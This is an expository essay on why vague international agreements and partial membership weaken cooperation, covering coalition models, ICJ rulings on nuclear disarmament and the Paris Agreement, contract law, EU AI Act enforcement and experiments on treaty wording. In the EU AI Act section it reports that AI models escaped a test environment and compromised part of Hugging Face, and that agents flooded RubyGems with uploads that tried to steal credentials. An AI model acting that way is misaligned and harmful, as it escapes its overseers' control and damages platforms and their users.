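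The number of countries that can form a stable agreement depends heavily on the shape of the cost curve. FAO works through Barrett's version, in which each extra cut costs a state more than the last. In that version, no more than three countries can form a stable agreement, even if a hundred share the problem. With ten countries, the three members raise total welfare from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. Under other cost and benefit curves, the stable number ranges from none to all.

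A more general result is that when many countries share a problem, a stable agreement does little to solve it. If one of a hundred members leaves, the other ninety-nine have little reason to change what they do, so the one that leaves loses almost nothing.

### When the absent state is a large one

Suppose the ten units of the linear example belong to eight states instead of ten. One state has size 3, and the other seven have size 1. The large state can contribute three units at three times the cost, and it benefits three times as much from every unit because it has three times as many people. A coalition now contributes whenever its members' combined size exceeds c.

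At c = 3.5, four small states can act without the large state, so its absence is tolerable. At c = 7.5, all seven small states have a combined size of 7 and would lose by contributing without the large state. The large state and five small ones have a combined size of 8, and they would all gain. A single absentee can therefore defeat an agreement that everyone else has signed, even though its absence may have done little harm when c was lower.

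Kolstad finds that a country's size does not affect its incentive to join but does affect how much the coalition achieves, so coalitions of large countries are more efficient. Nordhaus (2015) reaches a related result for climate policy in *Climate Clubs*. A country that acts alone and considers only its own losses will set a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. The average price would be 10 percent of the efficient one if there were ten equal countries, and he estimates about 12 percent given the actual sizes of the world's economies. A large outsider may therefore do something useful without any treaty, because it bears much of the damage itself.

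Members are less likely to comply when their restraint gives an outsider an advantage. If a fishing fleet stays in port while a large rival outside the agreement keeps fishing, it loses customers as well as fish. This raises g, each member's temptation to break the terms, and makes the compliance condition harder to meet.

### Small coalitions and unclear words

Barrett's coalition model treats membership as a choice but assumes that members comply. The compliance condition can be used to find when they would. In the example with ten equal states, a member that secretly stops contributing saves c but loses the benefit of 1 from its own contribution, so g = c − 1. With k members, cooperation is worth v = k − c a year to each of them. If δ is again 0.9 and a recognised breach ends all contributions, members comply only if others would recognise a breach with at least the probability shown here.

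| Members | Minimum p when c = 3.5 | Minimum p when c = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | Cannot hold |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The wording can be very loose if all ten states belong, because each has so much to lose. If six stay outside, it must be clear enough for the four members to recognise more than half of all breaches. Higher costs raise the required share in every row. In this model, vagueness and outsiders do more damage together than either would alone.

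The low figures in the last two rows depend on a doubtful threat, that the other members will stop contributing if one does. If one of the ten stopped, the other nine would each still gain 5.5 by continuing, so they probably would. The threat is believable in a coalition of the smallest workable size, where the remaining members would have no reason to continue, but such a coalition also needs the clearest wording.

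### Waiting until enough states have joined

A minimum participation clause keeps an agreement from taking effect until enough parties, or certain named ones, have joined. According to teaching slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) on Barrett's later work, a state that joins before then loses nothing, because the treaty is not yet in effect. In the linear example with c = 3.5, a clause that requires four members spares early joiners from paying 3.5 while they wait.

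Negotiators might then require all ten states to join. Each would get 6.5 if everyone joined and nothing if anyone refused, so each would have good reason to join. But if nine join and the tenth refuses, the nine can keep the requirement and get nothing, or amend it and get 5.5 each. If the tenth expects them to amend it, it stays out and gets 9.

The usual reply is to set the threshold at a level where the threat is credible. With a threshold of four, the threat not to act is credible because three states would not want to act on their own anyway. Legal procedure can also make a more ambitious threshold credible, since amending a treaty takes time and may require every signatory's consent. But a threshold of four produces the same small coalition as before, and only ensures that those four states start together. The clause often has this modest role in formal models. Kassab and Zaki, for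 example, find that their treaty game can end with high or low participation, and assume a ratification threshold that selects the high one.

A clause can also require that a particular state join, or that members account for a given share of the total problem. When c is 7.5 and one state has a size of 3, a threshold of five members would be worthless without the large state, while a threshold of 8 units of size would ensure that it joined. The size threshold gives the large state a veto, which it can use to demand better terms. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only if countries that produced 55 percent of the industrialised world's emissions in 1990 ratified it. After the United States refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which used this leverage before ratifying in 2004.

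Vague wording creates a further problem because the clause depends on the number of signatures, and a signature may commit a state to very little. Suppose four states sign and the treaty takes effect, but one of them reads its duty as requiring nothing new. Only the other three contribute, and they lose 0.5 each and soon stop, even though the agreement still formally has enough members.

Most clauses of this kind also apply only at the start, when they protect early joiners from being alone. If others leave when costs rise, the remaining members have no protection unless the text also releases them once their number falls below the threshold.

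### Making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol threatened to restrict trade with states that did not join, and *Earth stewardship* attributes the protocol's success partly to that threat. In the linear example, suppose c is again 3.5 and each member imposes a trade loss of 0.5 on every outsider without losing anything itself.

With four members, an outsider receives 4 and loses 2 in trade, leaving it with 2. It would get only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. With six members, an outsider is left with 3 but would get 3.5 by joining, so it joins. The rest follow because each new member increases the trade loss from staying out. Once all ten belong, a member that left would drop from 6.5 to 4.5. The agreement can therefore settle at four members or at ten, depending on whether membership passes five.

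Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude from simple theory that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game of this sort. The main objection to this approach is that the threat is weakest at the beginning, when few states can carry it out. Simulations in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* suggest starting with rewards while cooperation is rare and switching to punishment once it has spread.

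Another option is a minimum participation clause. If the treaty took effect only with seven members, it would start beyond the tipping point. The trade loss would also make the clause more credible. Six states might be tempted to go ahead without a seventh, but the seventh would gain nothing by holding out, since it would get 3 as an outsider and 3.5 as a member.

Rising costs weaken this arrangement because the trade loss stays the same as c goes up. At c = 6, a state that leaves a coalition of ten gets 4.5, while a member gets only 4, so states begin to leave even when all have joined.

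Nordhaus found the same weakness in a much more detailed model. In his proposed climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 percent or more was enough for full participation. At $50, a tariff of 5 percent or more secured over 90 percent of the possible gains. At $100, even a tariff of 10 percent did not bring every region in.

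He explains the failure at $100 by comparing what a large country would do alone with what the club requires. If a tenth of the worldwide damage falls on that country, joining at a target of $25 means raising its own carbon price from $2.50 to $25. At a target of $100, the country must go from $10 to $100, which costs far more, while the tariff does no more harm than before. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target, because so many countries chose to pay the tariff.

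The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and one objection is that they would. Nordhaus replies that governments should amend trade law to permit these tariffs and forbid retaliation. That requires a second international agreement, which the states targeted by the tariffs would have to accept. In his figures, with a price of $25, a tariff of 4 percent and the other rich countries already in the club, the United States is $44.1 billion a year better off inside than outside, and $36.7 billion of that comes from the tariffs it charges non-members. Without this income, its advantage from joining would be $7.4 billion a year, and a moderate trade war could cost more than that.

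The club would also conflict with existing trade rules, since its tariff applies to every product regardless of emissions. Nordhaus accepts this and would rather change the law openly than strain to interpret it. He also warns of serious danger to the trading system, and says governments should link climate to trade only if the climate benefits are clear enough to justify the risk.

For vague agreements, the more important assumption is that everyone can tell who is a member in good standing. A carbon price is a number, so customs officers can know whose goods to tax. If the club only required "ambitious climate action", any country could claim to qualify and avoid the tariff without changing anything. Unless the duties are clear, a penalty for staying outside gives states as much reason to join in name only as to join and comply.

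*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* cites work by Jon Hovi and colleagues that separates three tasks. A treaty has to persuade states to accept deep commitments, remain members, and do what they promised. The refunding club is meant to achieve all three by having members pay into a common fund that later repays them according to how much they cut emissions. The club needs no tariffs, but governments have to put in the money at the start, and someone has to measure the cuts.

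### What the pessimistic results depend on

The history of the Kyoto Protocol seems to confirm the pessimistic models. IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) reports a lecture in which Nordhaus said that countries dropped out one by one as soon as cutting emissions became costly, because leaving carried no penalty. This exaggerates the number of exits, since only Canada formally withdrew. The United States never ratified, and Japan and Russia remained parties but declined new targets.

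Nordhaus also ran his model with the original Kyoto countries and no tariff, and the coalition collapsed in every run. This adds little to the historical record, since no region in the model ever joins without a tariff. The model could hardly have produced another result, because it assumes that governments care only about their own national income and can leave without penalty.

Coalitions stay small in Barrett's basic model partly because states choose only once. *How to cooperate in the emissions game and other repeated public good games* criticizes most of the research for treating cooperation as a one-time choice, and describes a strategy for repeated play that can sustain the best outcome for the whole group. Under it, a state that falls short one year owes more the next, and the others reduce their efforts until it has made up the difference. The penalty is proportionate and temporary,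 so the injured states have less reason to waive it. But the strategy needs an agreed figure for what each state owed, which a vague text does not provide.

FAO warns that repeated interaction may not sustain cooperation in a large group if the parties can renegotiate. In one of its examples, at most 67 countries can sustain full cooperation. When cutting pollution becomes about a third cheaper, the number rises to 102, but the gains from cooperating fall by more than half because countries now cut more without a treaty. Karp and Simon measure the smallest reduction in costs that would support a coalition of any given size. Both results suggest that cheaper technology can sometimes sustain cooperation where stricter enforcement cannot.

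Most of these models also allow only one coalition. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* finds more cooperation with several overlapping coalitions than with a single one, under the same pessimistic assumptions. When states disagree about what a word means, overlapping coalitions could let those who share a strict reading form a smaller agreement inside the loose one.

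The coalition model also assumes that states are purely self-interested, but people in laboratory games often contribute more than self-interest predicts. Kolstad changes the model so that states also care about fairness and the total benefit. Cooperation then becomes rational in more situations, but the stable coalition gets smaller because states that care about the total benefit may contribute without joining. He cautions that results about individuals may not apply to governments.

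Finally, the models assume that each contribution helps about as much as the last. Nordhaus considers what would happen if damage became unlimited once total emissions passed some threshold. States could divide the work of staying below it in many ways. If they settled on one, a single country might have no reason to leave, though several acting together could still upset the arrangement by leaving and joining. Each state's contribution would be decisive, as in the coalition of four, but the group could be much larger. In a talk on climate treaties, Barrett (2016) argued that the international system is very bad at enforcement and very good at coordination, and that negotiators should design agreements accordingly. A threshold would help them only if they knew roughly where it was. If they could agree only to avoid "dangerous" levels, each state could place the threshold just beyond its own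 plans.

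## What courts and regulators do with vague terms and with non-parties

When the parties to a vague agreement dispute whether one of them has broken it, a judge or regulator can decide. But most international courts can hear a case only against a state that has accepted their authority, and a judge still needs terms definite enough to apply.

### Reading a treaty

Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith. Under Article 31, interpretation starts with the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. It also takes into account any later agreement between the parties on the treaty's meaning, later practice that shows such an agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the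 UN's main court, treats all this as a single operation rather than a series of steps.

Suppose country A took country C to court over the river treaty because C's factories were still discharging waste at a reading of 75. C would reply that it had always understood "harmful" to begin at 80. Under Article 31, the judge would give little weight to that private understanding and would ask what "harmful" ordinarily means and what the treaty was for. If the three governments had since endorsed a scientific report that fish die above 60, the judge might well set the threshold at 60, a limit C would never have agreed to. Where a court has authority over a treaty, a party that accepts a vague word risks being held to an interpretation it had refused.

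Scholars disagree about how predictable such rulings are. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought that every rule had a settled core of meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of uncertainty", where judges have some discretion. Meier (2021) argues in *Indeterminacy of International Law?* that rules of interpretation cannot fix a meaning at all, and that stability comes from what practising lawyers, judges and diplomats accept. If he is right, rulings on a vague clause that specialists have applied for decades may be easier to predict than rulings on a precise-looking clause that nobody has used.

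### Binding states that never joined

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that is not a party, unless that state consents. But Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind non-parties if it becomes customary international law. A rule is custom only if states generally follow it and do so because they think the law requires it. The rules in Article 31 meet this test, so the Court can apply them to France, which never joined the Convention.

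Few treaty rules easily become custom that binds states outside the treaty. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along a line equidistant from the coasts, as a 1958 convention provided. West Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it, and the International Court of Justice held that the rule did not bind it. For a treaty rule to become custom in so short a time, the Court said, participation had to be widespread and include the states whose interests the rule specially affected, and their practice had to be virtually uniform. The Court also counted the rule's vagueness against it, because the convention allowed a different line in "special circumstances" and states still disagreed about what those were.

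Customary international law is therefore a weak way to bind a great power that stays outside an agreement. If the state whose conduct matters most doesn't follow a supposed customary rule, its behaviour is evidence that the rule doesn't exist. Even if the rule does form, a state that objected openly while it was forming is usually not bound by it.

### The duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states as nuclear powers and requires the other parties to forgo nuclear weapons. In return, under Article VI, all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on "effective measures" to end the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline and provides no test for distinguishing good-faith negotiation from stalling.

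In 1996, at the request of the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central point, and the president decided it with his casting vote. Although the Assembly had not asked about disarmament, the judges unanimously found an obligation "to pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to it. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not mention a conclusion, but the Court reasoned that it required states to achieve a precise result by negotiating, not merely to negotiate. This demanding reading is hard to apply to any one state. A government can negotiate honestly for decades and fail because of the others, so the failure alone does not show who was in breach.

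The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, sought a judgment based on this opinion. The law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* reports that the country filed separate applications against nine states on 24 April 2014. They were the five recognised nuclear powers; India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the treaty; and North Korea, which had announced its exit. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction, so only those three cases went ahead.

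In the British case, the Marshall Islands argued that Britain was improving its nuclear forces, meant to keep them indefinitely, and had opposed other states' efforts to start negotiations (International Court of Justice, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race*, judgment of 2016). It asked the Court to order Britain to take all necessary steps within a year. The Marshall Islands took its phrase about bringing negotiations to a conclusion from the 1996 opinion.

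India and Pakistan had made no commitment under Article VI, so the case against them depended on a customary duty to disarm. *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (ILA Reporter, 2017) describes that duty as the basis of the claims. The *North Sea* test would have been a serious obstacle, because the states specially affected by a disarmament rule are presumably those with nuclear weapons.

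On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without reaching the merits, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case it required evidence that Britain knew, or could not have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands pointed to statements it had made at international conferences in September 2013 and February 2014, but the Court found that these did not specify what Britain had done wrong. The Court also declined to infer a dispute from votes on UN resolutions that contained many separate propositions, and it held that the lawsuit itself could not create the required dispute.

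The judges in the British case divided eight to eight, and the president again used the casting vote. *Separate opinion of Judge Sebutinde* calls the awareness requirement formalistic and alien to the Court's earlier decisions. *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf* argues that the majority should have distinguished Britain's case from the other two, because it concerned compliance with Article VI itself and he saw evidence that a dispute was already emerging before the application.

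The Marshall Islands could have tried to repair the defect by sending Britain a detailed complaint and filing again. But in February 2017 Britain narrowed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also consented and took part. A separate suit in the United States failed the same year, when a federal appeals court held that Article VI was not directly enforceable in American courts and that the claims raised political questions unsuited to judges. No international court has ruled on whether any state has broken Article VI.

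### The discretion in national climate pledges

In July 2025 the Court gave a much fuller reading of a loosely worded treaty, the 2015 Paris Agreement. The General Assembly had asked it what international law requires of states on climate change. Under the Agreement, each party must submit a national pledge every five years, and each new pledge "will" go beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". Some states told the Court that the content of a pledge was up to them.

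The Court rejected this by applying Article 31, according to the United Nations text of the opinion. It first determined the treaty's aim. In 2015 the parties had agreed to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. At meetings in 2021 and 2023 they resolved to pursue the lower figure and encouraged one another to align their targets with it. The Court treated those decisions as later agreements on the treaty's meaning and concluded that 1.5°C had become the primary goal.

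The Court then read "will" in the provision on pledges as stating a requirement, although the treaty uses the stronger "shall" elsewhere. Another article links the parties' ambition to the treaty's purpose, so the Court concluded that a pledge had to be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal. The treaty also requires parties to explain and account for their pledges, and the Court thought those provisions would be meaningless if a government could pledge whatever it liked.

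The resulting standard is due diligence. Each state must do its utmost, and the Court expects more from states with greater capacity or larger past emissions. A state that misses its pledge has not necessarily broken the treaty, because its duty is to make best efforts, using measures reasonably capable of reaching the target. Filing a pledge as a formality does not count as compliance.

This rules out the reading under which any pledge would do, but it does not settle whether a particular pledge is high enough. The Court said that the pledges must be capable of achieving the treaty's goals "when taken together". If they add up to too little, each government can still claim that its own share was fair and that the others fell short. "Due diligence" is also vague, although judges have more practice in applying it. The Court's reading may also lead governments that believed they had kept control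 of their pledges to sign fewer such texts or draft them more guardedly.

The Court also held that every state, including those outside the climate treaties, has customary duties to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it. It regarded full, good-faith compliance with the climate treaties as a sign that a party substantially meets these duties. A non-party may meet them by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not cooperate in this way, it bears "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet these duties.

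The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but on this view it still has the customary duties. The Court used the treaties to help work out what existing duties require. It did not claim that the Paris rules had themselves become custom, so it avoided the difficulty raised by the *North Sea* cases. However, a non-party has to meet its burden of proof only if somebody can bring it before a court.

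### Opinions and judgments

The International Court of Justice can give an advisory opinion on a legal question from a UN body without the consent of the states concerned. This allowed it to discuss the duties of nuclear powers in 1996 and of large emitters in 2025, but advisory opinions are not binding. A judgment in a case between states is binding, but only on those states. If the loser ignores it, the winner can ask the Security Council to act, but any of the five permanent members can veto enforcement. The United States used its veto in 1986, after Nicaragua had won a judgment against it.

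Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*, a law firm's note, describes the ICJ's unanimous climate opinion as non-binding but of substantial legal, political and moral weight. Any practical effect would depend mostly on how others use it. A national court with power over its own government can adopt the ICJ's reading, and a government can cite it when accusing another of making a weak pledge. The opinion makes others more likely to recognise a breach, but it adds no penalty.

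### When a contract is too vague to enforce

National courts can usually compel the parties before them, so whether a contract binds depends more on its wording. American courts ask whether the terms are certain enough to show when someone has broken the contract and what the remedy should be. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), New York's highest court refused to enforce an architect's promise to pay a draftsman a "fair share" of his profits, because it had no way to calculate the share. In 1981 the same court refused to enforce a clause that let a shop renew its lease at a rent "to be agreed upon". It indicated that it could have enforced the clause if the lease had contained a formula or named someone to set the rent.

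Judges enforce many vague terms when they can measure them against something outside the text. If a buyer promises to pay a "reasonable" price for ordinary steel, a judge can use the market price. "Harmful" in the river treaty would be easier to apply if the countries already shared a scientific standard.

A promise to negotiate in good faith raises the same problem as Article VI. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a bare promise of this kind was unenforceable. Each side in a negotiation may pursue its own interests and threaten to walk away, and a court could not tell when one side had a proper reason to leave.

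Many American courts will enforce a promise to negotiate in good faith if the parties meant to be bound and had settled enough of the deal. In a Delaware case, the drug companies SIGA and PharmAthene had agreed to negotiate in good faith over a licence for a smallpox drug, in line with a two-page term sheet labelled "Non Binding Terms". After the drug's prospects improved, SIGA raised the upfront payment it wanted from $6 million to $100 million and asked for far better terms on other points. The state's supreme court ruled in 2013 that SIGA had acted in bad faith. PharmAthene could recover its expected profits because the trial judge had found that the companies would otherwise have reached a deal. In 2015 the supreme court upheld an award of $113 million before interest.

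SIGA acted as the models predict a party will when its temptation has grown. It lost because a court had authority over it and could compare its new demands with the original term sheet, but Article VI came with no such document.

A contract can also be definite enough to enforce and still require very little. In early 2026 OpenAI published part of its contract with the US Department of War. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's AI system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI said that later changes in those laws and policies would not loosen the limits. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that such changes would loosen them, because American courts judge a use by the law in force when it takes place.

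One analysis, which covers only the language that OpenAI released, relies partly on *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a dispute over contracts that required savings banks to comply with "all applicable" laws. According to the analysis, the Supreme Court read this phrase as including laws passed later. On this reading, a company that wanted only the laws in force at signing to apply would need an explicit clause, and even that probably wouldn't hold against the government. The banks in *Winstar* also established that the government was liable for breaking its promises to them, so a clearer promise might at least have made a change of policy expensive. Under the published wording, the limit changes whenever the department changes its own policy.

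### Public promises and deception

A company that publishes a pledge usually makes no contract with the people who read it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act under deception law if the pledge is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

Snapchat, for example, told users that their messages disappeared, although recipients had several ways of keeping them. It settled with the FTC in 2014. Such settlements usually include an order against further misstatements, and violating it can bring heavy penalties. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

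Companies can be liable for statements they make outside advertisements. In 2002 California's supreme court allowed an activist to sue Nike over statements in its press releases and letters about working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The court reasoned that Nike had made factual claims about its own business that could influence buyers. The parties settled before trial.

Vague wording is a good defence in these cases. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive broke the ethics code he had publicly promoted. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because it considered such a code aspirational. A statement like "We take safety seriously" is very hard to prove false, whereas an investigator can check "We test every model before release" against the company's records.

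A company's promise is deceptive if the company does not intend to keep it or is already breaking it, but a change of mind is not deceptive in itself. A company that announces a weaker policy before acting on it will often avoid liability, so deception law does more to stop companies from quietly breaking a policy than from openly abandoning it. Some US states have gone further and passed laws requiring large AI developers to follow the safety policies they publish.

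### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU pairs a binding statute with a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against cyberattack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice to turn these broad duties into specific steps, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

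A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that the European Commission, which enforces these duties, has promised signatories "increased trust" and will concentrate on checking whether they follow the Code. Signing does not protect a company completely. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports that, for a separate code on labelling AI content, the Commission said adherence was not conclusive evidence of compliance.

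Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta. A company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets the same duties, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the differences. It can also expect more requests for information. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for a company that rejected it, much as the ICJ used the climate treaties as a benchmark for non-parties. But Meta offers its products in the EU, where the Commission can fine it.

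The Act itself is unclear about the duty to report serious incidents. Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote that definition for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models.

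In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Of the harms that trigger the duty to report, only "harm to property" could plausibly apply, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that this seems to mean physical property. On that reading, OpenAI had nothing to report. But the Commission's guidelines and the Code both extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI, which had signed the Code, reported the attack.

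It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that uncertainty about the duty may partly explain this. The institute favours interpreting the duty according to its purpose, as the ICJ did with the Paris Agreement, but neither the guidelines nor the Code binds a court, so a company could still challenge that interpretation. A model used only inside a company may fall outside the Act, because the Act mainly covers models on the EU market.

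On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked unnamed developers about safety, security and outside evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Companies can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

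In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Arab48 reported that the Commission had also written to Chinese companies, and that a request did not mean it had found a breach. A company outside the Code, or outside any agreement between governments, can therefore come under the Act if it wants European customers.

The Commission has few people for this work. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described draft procedural rules that would give the Commission more time. It would normally have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years, so that a company could not escape a fine by dragging out an investigation. But in Fearon's model a slow response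 weakens deterrence, and a company competing to release the next AI model may care little about a fine it could receive in 2036.

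## Controlled experiments on vague rules and partial membership

Most arguments about a treaty's wording never reach a judge. A government that wants to do something the treaty may not allow first asks its own lawyers, who have to guess what other governments would accept. Researchers can study this advice by giving many lawyers the same problem, changing a few words of the treaty for some of them, and comparing their answers. To study partial membership, they can offer groups of people an agreement that some may decline to join, and pay participants based on the outcome.

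### Lawyers and an invented satellite treaty

For *Convergent Flexibility*, Canfil recruited 450 law students and lawyers, mostly through national security law societies at five American law schools. About 41 percent had practised law. They competed for roughly $25,000 in prizes by writing legal advice, which judges scored for clarity, logic and persuasiveness. Canfil told them to spend about thirty minutes on the advice, but the median participant spent more than two hours.

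The case is set in 2039. Every country has ratified an Orbital Convention that allows each 1,000 "restricted" satellites and any number of "permitted" ones. One country has reached its limit and has invented a new satellite, XNS. Launching XNS would violate the treaty if it counts as restricted.

Canfil varied three things in a 2×2×2 design and randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight resulting versions of the case. XNS either differed only slightly from earlier satellites or followed a path that never exactly repeats and depends on the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon. The treaty's definition of a restricted satellite was either precise or imprecise. The client was either a neutral UN registration authority or the government that had invented XNS, which described XNS as a top national priority.

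The precise definition referred, for example, to a satellite's "planetary barycenter", the centre of mass of a planet and its moons. The imprecise one referred to a "gravitational centerpoint", a broader category that includes planetary barycenters. Canfil expected the broader term to apply better to new inventions. An 1885 park rule against vehicles would have covered the motor car, while one against horse-drawn carriages would not.

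Participants said whether XNS was restricted or permitted and how confident they were. Canfil combined the answers into a seven-point score, from −3 (certainly permitted) to 3 (certainly restricted). The table gives the average scores for the neutral client, calculated from the simplest regression in Canfil's *Supplementary Material for Convergent Flexibility*.

| Treaty text | Familiar satellite | New kind of satellite |
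|---|---|---|
| Precise | 2.2 | −2.0 |
| Imprecise | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Participants were confident that the precise text restricted the familiar satellite and almost as confident that it permitted the new one. They leaned towards thinking that the imprecise text restricted both.

Canfil reports these results as effects of 1.659 and −4.837, both highly significant. The first is how much precise wording raised the score when the satellite was familiar. The second is how much that effect changed when the satellite was new, so it is not the gap between any two groups. Their sum is about −3.2, so precise wording moved the advice on a new satellite more than three points towards "permitted". The values in the appendix differ slightly, but not enough to matter.

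Working for the government that wanted to launch XNS lowered the score by only 0.272, which was not statistically significant. Canfil concludes that lawyers will not stretch a text very far to please a client. But the client did affect the reasons participants gave. Those who recommended restraint to the neutral authority relied mostly on the plain meaning of the treaty, while those who recommended it to the government wrote more about credibility. One warned that "Other countries will still likely view XNS as restricted". Reputation would have to work this way in a self-enforcing agreement, with lawyers predicting the reaction abroad and advising against the breach.

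The result for clients is uncertain. The margin of error around −0.272 runs from about −0.6 to just above zero, so a modest shift towards the client remains possible. When Canfil's regression allows the client's effect to differ between versions, the largest shift, −0.62, occurs with the imprecise text and the familiar satellite, and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The participants were also trying to impress contest judges and did not risk dismissal by a minister for an unwelcome answer.

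The government could choose only whether to launch. Canfil expects that when a policy can vary by degrees, as a pollution limit can, advisers will pick the most advantageous reading they can still defend.

### Why the trial does not isolate vagueness

Of the four provisions in the imprecise definition, two used general terms and two used vague ones, so no participant saw a text that was only general or only vague. Canfil mixed them on purpose. Earlier research suggested that vague wording encourages evasion, so he reasoned that if the advice still leaned towards restriction, the general terms must have outweighed the vague ones.

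That reasoning depends on the vague provisions having pushed lawyers towards "permitted", which the trial does not show. The provisions may have had little effect or made some lawyers more cautious. One participant argued that any uncertainty about the criteria favoured the regulator over the country that wanted to launch.

An average can also hide disagreement, which vague wording would be expected to produce. In the regressions in Canfil's appendix, scores under the imprecise text typically differed from their predicted values by about 2.2 points. Together with the whole-sample figures, this implies a spread of no more than about 1.4 points under the precise text. On a scale from −3 to 3, a spread of 2.2 means many participants reached opposite conclusions from the same words. A government that wanted permissive advice under the imprecise text would probably have needed to ask only a few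 lawyers to get it.

The trial gives good evidence that a list of specific prohibitions fails when somebody invents something not on the list. It also suggests that general terms can cover such inventions, although the mixed text makes that less certain. The trial cannot show what a purely vague clause would do, and constructive ambiguity often depends on such clauses.

### Founding an institution while others stay out

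Every country in the Orbital Convention is a member, and none may leave. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) studied the opposite situation, in which the duty was clear but people could decline it.

The experiment took place in Amsterdam with groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 points and decided how many to put into a common pot. In one version, each point in the pot gave each of the four players 0.4 points, including those who contributed nothing. A player who contributed a point therefore lost 0.6 points, while the group as a whole gained 0.6. In the other version, each point in the pot gave every player 0.65 points.

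Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to put in all 20 points. The volunteers learned how many of them there were and then voted on whether to form it, and a single "no" stopped it. If it went ahead, its members shared a running cost of 2 points. In Kosfeld and colleagues' theory, the organisation punishes members who hold back, but in the main experiment members had no option to contribute less than 20 points. A separate test with real penalties gave similar results, though players learned more slowly.

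These are the payoffs in the 0.4 version if outsiders contribute nothing. Without an organisation or any contributions, everyone keeps 20.

| Members | Each member receives | Each outsider receives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | No outsiders |

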